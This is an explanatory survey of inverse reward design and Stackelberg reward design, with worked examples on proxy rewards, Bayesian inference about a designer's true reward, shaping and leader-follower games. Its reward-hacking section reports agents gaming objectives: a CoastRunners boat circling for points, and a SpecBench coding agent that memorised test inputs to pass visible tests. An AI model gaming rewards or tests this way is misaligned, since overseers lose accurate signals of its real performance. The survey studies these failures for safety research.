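# Inverse reward design and Stackelberg reward design: inferring what a designer wants from the reward the designer wrote

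## True rewards, proxy rewards, leaders and followers

Inverse reward design is the problem of working out what a designer wants from the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function gives a number to each situation an artificial agent can get into, and the agent tries to collect the highest total it can. Writing one that captures everything the designer cares about is hard, and most are only roughly right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Inverse Reward Design* and argued that an agent should treat its reward function as an observation about the designer's wishes, not as the definition of them. Stackelberg reward design is the designer's problem of choosing a reward function based on how an agent will respond to it. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves first and the others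 react.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story. Alice, an engineer, is building a robot called Rob that has to find its way to a target. She expects Rob to meet mostly grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell these apart and bases the reward on its output. Rob earns reward for reaching the target quickly and for keeping off the grass where possible. Rob then meets lava, which the perception system was never trained on. Its classification is meaningless, so the reward that depends on it is arbitrary, and Rob may well drive straight in. Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it.

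### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a task like Rob's is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (for Rob, the cells of a map), a set of actions (a step in one of the four compass directions), a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps available. It also has a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An MDP without its reward function is a world model, which for Rob is the map and how movement works on it.

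A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run through the states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Since both the choice of action and its result may be random, a single policy can produce many trajectories. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In many papers, the run goes on forever instead of ending at a fixed horizon. To keep the total finite, these papers multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step before the reward arrives.

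Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with rewards that are linear in features. A feature is something about a state that matters for the reward, such as whether the cell is grass, and the feature counts φ(ξ) record how much of each feature a trajectory contains. Each feature has a weight. The reward of a trajectory is r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ), where the dot means: multiply each count by its weight and add up. In some of their experiments Alice's reward is worth +1 on the target, +0.1 on dirt and −0.2 on grass. A trajectory that crosses four dirt cells and two grass cells and ends on the target therefore earns

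(1 × 1) + (4 × 0.1) + (2 × −0.2) = 1.0.

A route of the same length over six dirt cells earns 1.6, so Rob prefers it. For a policy that produces many trajectories, the same sum uses expected feature counts, so a short list of numbers represents all of the agent's behaviour in the calculation.

How much linearity restricts the reward function depends on the features. If there are finitely many states and each has its own feature, any reward function on states is linear. With only a few features, linearity does rule out some reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if Rob perceived terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no set of weights would represent Alice's wishes well.

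### What Alice wants and what Alice writes

The true reward, r*, with weights w*, expresses what the designer wants, but the agent cannot observe it. The proxy reward, with weights w̃, is what the designer writes down. The training environment consists of the situations Alice had in mind when she chose her proxy, regardless of where Rob practises. A test environment is one that Rob meets later and that Alice may never have considered.

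The existence of a true reward is an assumption. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explicitly assume that the designer has preferences between trajectories, that a reward function represents them, and that the designer could write out that function with enough time. Before doing that work, the designer is uncertain what the function would be. Someone who doubts that people have preferences this complete will also doubt that there is any w* to infer, and the mathematics cannot settle whether there is one.

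An example with invented numbers shows how the proxy and the true reward can differ. Suppose that lava has its own feature, and that Alice's true weight on it is −10 but her proxy gives it a weight of 0 because she didn't think of lava. All her other weights are right. The training environment has no lava, so the two rewards give every trajectory there the same value. Rob is then moved to a test environment with two equally long routes to the target.

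| Route to the target | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four dirt cells, two grass cells | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four dirt cells, two lava cells | 1.4 | −18.6 |

A literal agent, which maximises the proxy exactly as written, goes through the lava. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best available behaviour, is 1.0 − (−18.6) = 19.6.

Regret measures how far an outcome falls short of the best one, not whether it did harm. If Rob crossed two cells of grass when an all-dirt route of equal length was open, the regret would be 0.6, but Alice might still be glad she had built the robot. Marklund and colleagues criticize much of the theory of misspecified rewards on these grounds. They argue that one can only tell whether an agent did damage by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

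### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguished two ways a badly chosen objective can cause harm. A negative side effect occurs when the objective covers one task and omits the rest of the environment, which makes the agent in effect indifferent to everything omitted. In the paper's example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many things a robot could break, and no designer will list them all. Rob's lava is the same kind of case.

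Reward hacking, in their sense, is finding an easy solution that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and did not need to finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

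The distinction between the two is not sharp, and later authors often use "reward hacking" for both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies the term whenever optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. By this broad definition, Rob's drive into the lava is reward hacking, even though Rob has found no clever trick.

A proxy can omit something the designer values without doing any damage. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, then whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the true reward ranks the first set at least as high as the second. This fails if the proxy omits the bedroom as well, because it then ranks a clean attic above a clean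 bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would rather have the two rooms. Whether omissions do damage depends on how much the omitted things are worth together, compared with the things that remain.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, the "base policy". This correlation explains why designers settle on faulty proxies. In CoastRunners, for example, points and progress go together when people play normally. Hard optimisation leads the agent to behave in ways outside that range, where the correlation may fail.

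These problems persisted as agents improved. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks and tests that checked each feature separately, then scored the programs on hidden tests that used the features in combination. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Some of that gap may be due to bad programming, especially since weaker models showed larger gaps. That explanation is less plausible for one 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

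### Learning from what somebody does

An agent that treats a proxy as evidence about the true reward needs a rule for weighing that evidence, and this literature uses Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The starting probabilities are the prior and the final ones are the posterior.

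A person in a windowless office wonders whether it is raining. It rains on 20 percent of days. A colleague who brings an umbrella on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry days walks in with one. The chance of rain and an umbrella is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of no rain and an umbrella is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given the umbrella, the probability of rain is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent.

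The inference depends on the assumption about the colleague's habits. If the colleague carried the umbrella every day, both hypotheses would predict the observation equally well and the probability of rain would stay at 20 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same rule to Alice's proxy instead of the umbrella, so they need an assumption about how designers choose proxies. Their agent learns little about lava because Alice wrote the proxy for a world without lava and could have written the same one whatever she thought of lava.

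### Leaders and followers

A teacher who announces how the course grade will be calculated is in a position rather like Alice's. In game theory, the teacher is the leader, who commits first, and the students are followers, who observe the commitment and then respond. A follower's best response is the one that serves the follower best, given the leader's commitment. The leader gains from moving first only by working out that response in advance. This is a Stackelberg game, and *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) defines it compactly.

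*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces reward design with the example of grading. Students graded only on a final exam may skip classes and homework and cram the night before. Counting homework and attendance as well gives them a reason to study through the term.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a numerical example set in a classroom. A student has a fixed amount of effort to spend on studying, cheating in the test, or copying homework answers from the internet. Each unit of effort adds 3 to the test score if spent cheating, 3 to the homework score if spent copying, and 2 to each score if spent studying. Cheating therefore raises the test score more than studying does, and copying raises the homework score more than studying does.

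Suppose for simplicity that scores rise in proportion to effort, and that the test carries a share p of the grade. A unit of studying is then worth 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 for any p, while cheating is worth 3p and copying 3(1 − p). If only the test counts, p is 1 and the student cheats. If p is 1/2, cheating and copying are worth 1.5 each, so the student studies. Studying is a best response for any p from 1/3 to 2/3. At exactly 2/3, cheating is worth as much as studying, so the teacher's success depends on how the student breaks the tie. Game theorists either assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor (the optimistic convention) or prepare for the follower to pick the tied option that is worst for the leader (the pessimistic convention).

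Suppose a unit of studying added only 1 to each score. A student could then reach the same two scores by putting a third of a unit of effort into cheating and a third into copying, with a third left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no rule under which higher scores earn higher grades can get the student to study.

The grade is a weighted sum of features, like Rob's reward, but its weights are a poor guide to what the teacher values. A teacher who doesn't care about homework may still give it half the marks because of what students will do to get them. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell whether the proxy differs from the true reward on purpose, as the teacher's does, or because the designer overlooked something, as Alice did.

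Students also have aims of their own, and the follower in Wu and colleagues' model likewise already has a reward, which the leader can only add to. Rob has only the reward Alice wrote. For an agent like that, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes an exact correspondence with a Stackelberg game, in which the reward function is the designer's commitment and the agent's optimal policy is the follower's best response. That description fits an agent that takes its reward literally, but not one that reasons about why the designer chose that reward. We can therefore ask which reward a designer should write, given how the agent will respond, and what an agent should conclude from the reward its designer wrote.

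## Before 2017: choosing a reward for another agent to maximise

Economists, control engineers and computer scientists had all studied the designer's side of the problem before anyone tried to invert it. They asked what a designer should offer another party so that the party's best choice is also the one the designer wants. The oldest version considers only two firms and the order in which they move, without a reward function.

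### The value of moving first

In 1934 economists had well-developed theories of markets with many competing firms and of markets with a single seller, but they disagreed about the cases in between. Heinrich von Stackelberg tried to settle these cases in a book now available in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011).

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. If one firm produces q units, the other earns most by producing (12 − q)/2. When both choose simultaneously, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead goes first and produces 6 units, the other's best response is to produce 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

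Once the follower has chosen 3 units, the leader would do better making 4.5, which would earn 20.25. A follower who expected the leader to cut back would produce more than 3. This is why Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, insists that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment before acting.

Von Stackelberg did not expect such an arrangement to last. He predicted that the firm that gave in would eventually try to regain its dominance (quoted in Wako and Ohta, *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*). If both firms in the example try to lead and produce 6 units each, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

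*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* includes a smaller game for which we can calculate the exact value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Top, which gives a higher payoff than Bottom in either column. The follower foresees this and picks Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to Bottom, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 3. The commitment has to be binding, because if the leader only announced Bottom and the follower picked Right, the leader could switch to Top and get 4. A follower who expected that switch would stay with Left.

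Committing to a gamble is better still. Suppose the leader commits to playing Top with probability p. The follower then expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, and so prefers Right as long as p is below 1/2. The leader's expected payoff is

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p.

At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses Right. Just above 1/2, the follower switches to Left and the leader's payoff drops to about 1.5. The follower must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A follower who saw the draw first would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the leader would average 2.5.

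The monograph wrongly attributes the whole gain, from 2 to 3.5, to randomising. Committing to Bottom without randomising already raises the leader's payoff to 3. The monograph also cites Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir's 2010 proof that, in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players' interests are directly opposed, commitment gains the leader nothing.

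*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies leaders who commit to a strategy together with payments that depend on the outcome. In the game above, a leader who cannot credibly commit to Bottom could play Top and promise the follower 1 for choosing Right. The follower then gets 1 in either column. If the follower breaks the tie by choosing Right, the leader keeps 4 − 1 = 3, the same as from committing to Bottom.

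### Announcing a rule

Control theorists have studied promises of this kind since the 1970s. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) describes the "reverse Stackelberg game", in which the leader announces a function from the follower's possible decisions to the leader's own, and the follower's choice then determines what the leader does. For example, a road authority can announce a toll that depends on how much traffic uses the road. The ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the function is constant, so drivers face the same toll whatever they do.

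*Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to an electricity company that wants a household to use less power. Let y be the household's consumption, v the company's payment, and c the announced rule, so that v = c(y). The company first finds the combination of consumption and payment it most prefers. It then looks for a rule under which the household, acting in its own interest, chooses that consumption and receives that payment.

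The payment has to depend on y, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the household's satisfaction from y units is 12y − y² and that each unit costs 4. Without a payment, the household uses 4 units, which leaves it with a net satisfaction of 16. Using 3 would leave it with 15. A payment of slightly more than 1, on condition that the household uses no more than 3 units, is therefore enough to make it cut back. If the same payment were unconditional, the household would still use 4.

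A real company would not know the household's satisfaction function, so Ratliff and colleagues have the company estimate it from the household's responses to earlier offers. Suppose the company assumes the form ay − by² and has seen the household use 4 units at a price of 4. It now offers 2 for every unit saved, which makes each unit effectively cost 6, and consumption falls to 3. The two responses give the equations a − 8b = 4 and a − 6b = 6, so a is 12 and b is 1. The estimate would be distorted if the household used more power in the hope of a better offer later, and Ratliff and colleagues explicitly assume that it does not.

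A reward function is also a rule of this kind. Alice assigns a number to each trajectory in advance, and Rob's actions determine which number it receives. In some ways Alice's position is easier than the company's, because her numbers cost her nothing and don't have to outweigh a satisfaction function of Rob's own. If she knew the best trajectory, she could reward only that one. But her rule also assigns numbers to trajectories she has never thought about.

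The control literature has strong results for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, though Groot and colleagues concede that real applications seldom meet these conditions. Some authors call these games "inverse Stackelberg games", which is misleading because "inverse" in inverse reward design means reasoning back from a finished reward to the aim behind it. In these games, the follower knows the rule and responds to it, and nobody tries to infer what the leader wants. The company in Ratliff and colleagues' paper does make an inference, but as a leader learning about its follower, whereas Rob is a follower learning about Alice.

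### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. If it is rewarded only for reaching the goal, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it extra reward for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward repeatedly.

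Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way around this in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potential rises by 1 with every metre towards the goal. A metre forward earns 1, a metre back costs 1, and a loop earns nothing.

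The extra rewards cannot change which policy is optimal. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the run is infinite, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. All policies that start from s₀ therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. With a fixed horizon, a term for the last state also remains, so the designer has to give all final states the same potential.

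Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward for steps between states does not have this form, adding it changes the optimal behaviour for some environment and some original reward. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe addition for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. Other kinds of change, such as doubling every reward, can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterised all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

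In Stackelberg terms, potential-based shaping changes the leader's commitment without changing the follower's best response. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policies, so someone inferring a reward from behaviour can't tell them apart, even with a perfect record of optimal behaviour.

### Paying another agent to behave differently

By contrast, Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes wanted to change rewards in order to alter behaviour. In "policy teaching", which they introduced in 2008, an agent has its own decision problem and rewards. An interested party cares what the agent does but can influence it only by adding to those rewards, within a limited budget. The task is to choose the additions so that the agent's new optimal policy serves the interested party as well as the budget allows.

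Ma, Han and colleagues write in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* that Zhang and Parkes solved this with mixed-integer programming, a method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Zhang and Parkes assumed that the agent responds with a deterministic optimal policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step.

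Ma and colleagues' own example, from a later model in which the follower sometimes errs, is about as small as such a problem can be. The follower chooses between two final states. The first is worth 0 to the follower and 1 to the leader, and the second is worth 1 to the follower and 0 to the leader. The leader can add a payment x to the first state, at a cost of x. The follower picks the first state with probability

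1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.1)),

so it nearly always takes the better option and errs more often when the two are close. At x = 1 it is indifferent, and the leader's expected benefit of 0.5 falls short of the cost by 0.5. At about x = 1.2 the follower complies 89 percent of the time, and the leader's net result is −0.32. That beats every payment close to it, so a search by small improvements that began with a generous offer would stop there. Yet the leader does best by paying nothing.

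The answer depends on how much the leader values the first state. If that state were worth 3 to the leader instead of 1, the best payment would be about 1.33 and the leader's net gain would be 1.56.

The interested party may not know how much the agent values its alternatives. Ma and colleagues report that Zhang and others developed a binary search for this case in 2009. If an agent with only two options refuses a payment of 0.5 to switch from the one it prefers but accepts 1.5, it values that option between 0.5 and 1.5 more than the other, and an offer of 1 will halve the range. The leader does the learning here, as with the electricity company.

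### Rewards for limited agents

Policy teaching starts from a conflict of interest. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed in 2009 and 2010 that a designer can have good reason to write something other than the true reward even when there is no conflict. Their designer faces a range of possible environments and a set of reward functions to choose from, and judges the agent by a "fitness function", which plays the part of the true reward. The optimal reward problem is to choose, from the allowed set, the reward r̃ that maximises

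E[r*(ξ)], where ξ is the trajectory the agent produces when given r̃.

The expectation is over the environments and the randomness in the agent's behaviour. If the agent always finds an optimal policy, the designer cannot do better than to give it r* itself. An agent with limited foresight or limited time to learn may score higher on r* if the designer gives it a different reward to maximise.

For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead might come to a fork. The left path gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends. The right path gives nothing on the first step and 10 on the second. Given the true reward, the agent goes left and the designer gets 1. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for the first step to the right, the agent goes right and the designer gets 10. The bonus makes up for the agent's short sight and isn't something the designer values in itself. An agent that looked two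 steps ahead wouldn't need it.

Shaping could supply such bonuses everywhere. If the potential of each state equals the maximum true reward an agent can still expect to collect from there, the agent only needs to look one step ahead to act optimally. But the designer would have to solve the whole problem first to calculate those potentials. From 2010 onwards, Jonathan Sorg, working with Singh and Lewis, studied how to compute good rewards for limited agents.

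In one of Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulations, an agent lived on a grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. Agents whose reward also depended on thirst reached a higher fitness than agents rewarded for fitness alone. Thirst affected fitness only by preventing eating, so an agent with a limited lifetime could learn to drink much sooner if its reward reflected thirst directly.

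Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopted this formulation in 2017 but placed the limitation in the designer instead of the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto's designer deliberately departs from the true reward to make up for the agent's limitations, whereas Alice does so by mistake, and Rob may be an excellent planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume only that her reward works reasonably well in the training environment. The short-sighted agent at the fork should take its bonus literally because the designer meant it to be followed, but Rob has no such reason to trust a weight of zero on lava.

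## 2017: reading the designer's reward as evidence

Rob has a proxy that gives lava a weight of zero, and he has to decide how strongly that zero counts as evidence of what Alice wants. That depends on which environment Alice wrote the proxy for and how well she tends to choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented inverse reward design at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2017. In their example, a designer thinking of clean roads may write a reward that makes a car drive too fast on snow.

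### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from Singh, Lewis and Barto's problem of choosing the proxy whose resulting behaviour earns the most true reward. They write this reward design problem as a tuple, or ordered list, of four things:

⟨r*, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃)⟩.

Here r* is the true reward, M̃ is a world model of the training environment, and R̃ is the set of proxies the designer could write. The agent model π gives the probability of each trajectory in M̃ if the agent receives the proxy r̃.

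An inverse reward design (IRD) problem is the tuple

⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃), r̃⟩,

in which R, a set of candidate true rewards, replaces r*, and r̃ is the proxy the designer actually wrote. The agent assumes that r̃ is an approximate solution to the designer's problem and tries to recover r* from it.

| | For the designer | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| True reward r* | known | to infer, from the candidates in R |
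| Training environment M̃ | known | known |
| Available proxies R̃ | known | known |
| Agent model π | known | known |
| Proxy r̃ | to choose | known |

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that the sets R and R̃ can differ. Alice might be able to write weights only for dirt and grass, while the candidates for her true reward also cover lava.

Less obviously, the agent has to know the training environment. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand this requirement. A company that makes household robots might fill a warehouse with mock living rooms and have engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. The training environment is then the warehouse, which the company can describe to the robot. The training environment can also be understood as the designer's mental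 picture of where the robot will work. In that case the robot has to guess what the designer pictured, and the definition doesn't help it do so.

### How a designer chooses a proxy

To infer the true reward from a proxy, the agent needs a designer model, which gives the probability that a designer with a given true reward writes a given proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that this probability increases with how well the proxy works in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, and doesn't depend on how well it works anywhere else.

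They turn this into a formula in a few steps. Take a proxy w̃ and work out how an agent with that proxy would behave in M̃. Record the expected feature counts of that behaviour and call them φ̃. Its expected true reward is then w*·φ̃. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The designer rationality β is a number from zero upwards. At zero, the designer picks proxies blindly, and all of them are equally likely. As β grows, the designer more and more reliably picks one of the best.

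Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that the true weights are w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior. Z(w) is a normalising constant, the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the feature counts that proxy would produce. If the weights can vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, and the weights need bounds to keep it finite.

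### Two routes to the target

Suppose the training environment offers two routes. Route A crosses four dirt cells and route B crosses two grass cells. Alice's proxy gives dirt a weight of −1, grass −3 and lava 0. Route A is worth −4 and route B −6, so the robot takes A.

The robot considers three candidates for Alice's true reward and starts with equal probabilities for them. Let β be 1, and suppose that half of the proxies Alice could have written lead to each route. If her true weights are (−1, −3, 0), for dirt, grass and lava in that order, the probability that she writes a proxy leading to A is

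e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881.

| Candidate true reward | Value of A | Value of B | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

The probability of her exact proxy is smaller, because she could have written many other proxies that also lead to A. This divides all three likelihoods by the same number, so the posterior doesn't change. Each posterior probability is the likelihood divided by the sum of all three, 1.881.

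The robot now has good reason to doubt that Alice minds grass no more than dirt, because if that were true, she would have chosen a proxy that leads to the worse route. It still can't tell the first two candidates apart, since they differ only on lava. Raising β, which means putting more faith in Alice, doesn't change this. At β = 3 the posterior is 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001, and the first two candidates stay equally likely however large β becomes.

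If Alice had written −10 for lava instead of 0, the robot would still have taken route A in training, so the posterior would be the same. An agent that applies the formula to this training environment therefore can't distinguish an explicit warning about lava from an oversight. A natural reply is that a designer who writes a penalty for lava has lava in mind, so the training environment should include some. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell similarly advised designers who notice that the training environment lacks something the robot will meet later to add it.

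### Why the sum runs over proxies

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought Z(w) was a mistake. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the observation, which is a sum over hypotheses, and the hypotheses here are true rewards. The reviewer called it "a very strange statement" that the constant was computed over proxies, and worried that the paper's central idea was confused. After reading the reply, the reviewer understood the point and updated the score.

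The calculation has two constants, which Mindermann and colleagues set out separately. The reviewer was thinking of the one that makes the posterior sum to 1, which is 1.881 in the example. It is the same for all candidates, so the robot can compute it at the end without further planning. The other, Z(w), makes the probabilities of all the proxies Alice might write sum to 1, assuming her true weights are w. It differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel.

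In the example, all three candidates value route A at −4, so exp(β w·φ̃) is e⁻⁴ for each. Without Z(w), the robot would learn nothing about which candidate is right. Leaving out Z(w) can also mislead the robot. A candidate with weights of +5 for dirt and +20 for grass values route A at 20 and route B at 40. Its numerator, e²⁰, would be far larger than the others, even though the candidate implies that Alice picked a much worse route. Dividing by Z(w) compares what Alice's proxy achieved with what other proxies could have achieved, which reduces this candidate's likelihood to about two in a billion.

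Z(w) also makes the calculation slow. To find the value of a proxy Alice didn't write, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would have behaved with that proxy. That behaviour doesn't depend on Alice's true reward, so Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy, store the resulting trajectories and reuse them for every candidate. With a thousand proxies and a thousand candidates, this takes a thousand plans instead of a million. But ten features with ten possible weights each give ten billion proxies, which would still take ten billion plans.

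The answer also depends on which proxies are included. In the example, half of them lead to each route if dirt and grass can have any weight from −5 to 5. If Alice can write only penalties, from −5 to 0, just a quarter of the proxies lead to route A. She was then less likely to end up there by accident, so her choice is stronger evidence, and the posterior probability of the third candidate falls from 0.063 to 0.029. If every proxy led to route A, her choice would provide no evidence.

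### Estimating the constant from a sample

Since the full sum is usually out of reach, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The more direct one draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each, and adds up their terms. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself, as though Alice might have written her true reward. This gives

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φ_i),

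where φ_w is the feature counts of an agent that optimises w, and φ_i is those of an agent that optimises the sampled proxy number i.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suggests why the extra term helps. It notes that the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often close to the total, and that no behaviour scores higher on w than the behaviour that optimises w. If the robot in the example samples only two proxies and both happen to lead to route B, it would judge Alice's proxy 55 times as likely under the first candidate as under the third without the extra term, and 17 times as likely with it. The correct ratio is 7.4, so a sample of two still gives a poor estimate, but the extra term makes the error much smaller.

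The robot plans only once for each sampled proxy, but computing φ_w requires a new plan for every candidate it considers. This is manageable on a small grid but quickly becomes a burden in larger environments.

Printed versions of this formula differ in the first term. The thesis has exp(β w·φ_w), which must be right. The Hadfield-Menell and colleagues paper in the conference proceedings has exp(w·φ_w), which is the same when β is 1. Some copies have just w·φ_w, which can make the probability negative. In the example, w·φ_w is −4 for the first candidate. Adding −4 instead of e⁻⁴, which is about 0.02, to a few small positive numbers would make the constant negative, and therefore the probability too.

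### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies. It borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches somebody perform a task and infers what reward that person is pursuing. In the maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, a person with reward weights w follows trajectory ξ with probability

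exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)),

where the sum covers every trajectory ξ′ in the environment. Better trajectories are more likely, but the person sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put φ̃, the feature counts that Alice's proxy produces in training, in place of φ(ξ), and raise the result to the power β:

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′))]^β.

As written, this treats all candidates as equally likely beforehand. With another prior, the right-hand side would also include P(w).

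If β is 5, the bracket raised to that power is the probability of five independent demonstrations with feature counts φ̃. The robot can therefore plan in the training environment with Alice's proxy, treat the planned behaviour as β demonstrations from a person, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better the robot thinks Alice is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts that behaviour as.

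A NeurIPS reviewer who recommended acceptance called this interpretation a pleasant surprise, but wanted to see the method tried on a real problem with a human-written reward.

In the two-route example, the approximation gives exactly the same posterior as the full calculation. Each route has one trajectory, and half of the proxies lead to it, so counting trajectories gives the same result as counting proxies. If Alice can write only penalties, the full calculation gives the third candidate a probability of 0.029, but the approximation still gives 0.063 because it ignores which proxies were available. The approximation should work best when the number of trajectories of each kind is roughly proportional to the number of proxies that produce them, but nothing guarantees this. It is faster than the full calculation because the robot never has to plan for the proxies Alice didn't write, and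 for rewards that add up step by step, a single backward pass through the environment gives the sum over all trajectories.

Another reviewer asked whether the maximum-entropy assumption was necessary. Inverse reinforcement learning often needs a similar assumption because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but here the designer has already supplied a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the assumption in the approximation just described, which is optional, and in their agent model. They suppose that Alice expects a slightly unreliable robot, which follows a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)).

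The agent model is optional too. The two-route example doesn't use it, because the robot there always takes the route with the higher proxy reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) likewise uses the best trajectory under the proxy. For a robot that always takes the better route, only the ratio of Alice's weights matters. Their size also matters with the unreliable robot, which takes route A only 88 percent of the time under her proxy but would take it practically every time if she multiplied all her weights by ten.

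No agent model removes the ambiguity the reviewer had in mind. Alice's proxy is a complete reward function, but the robot uses it only to infer what behaviour she wanted in training, and many possible true rewards are consistent with that behaviour.

### Shifting every trajectory by the same amount

In Proposition 1, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the posterior over true rewards stays the same if the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment change by the same vector φ₀.

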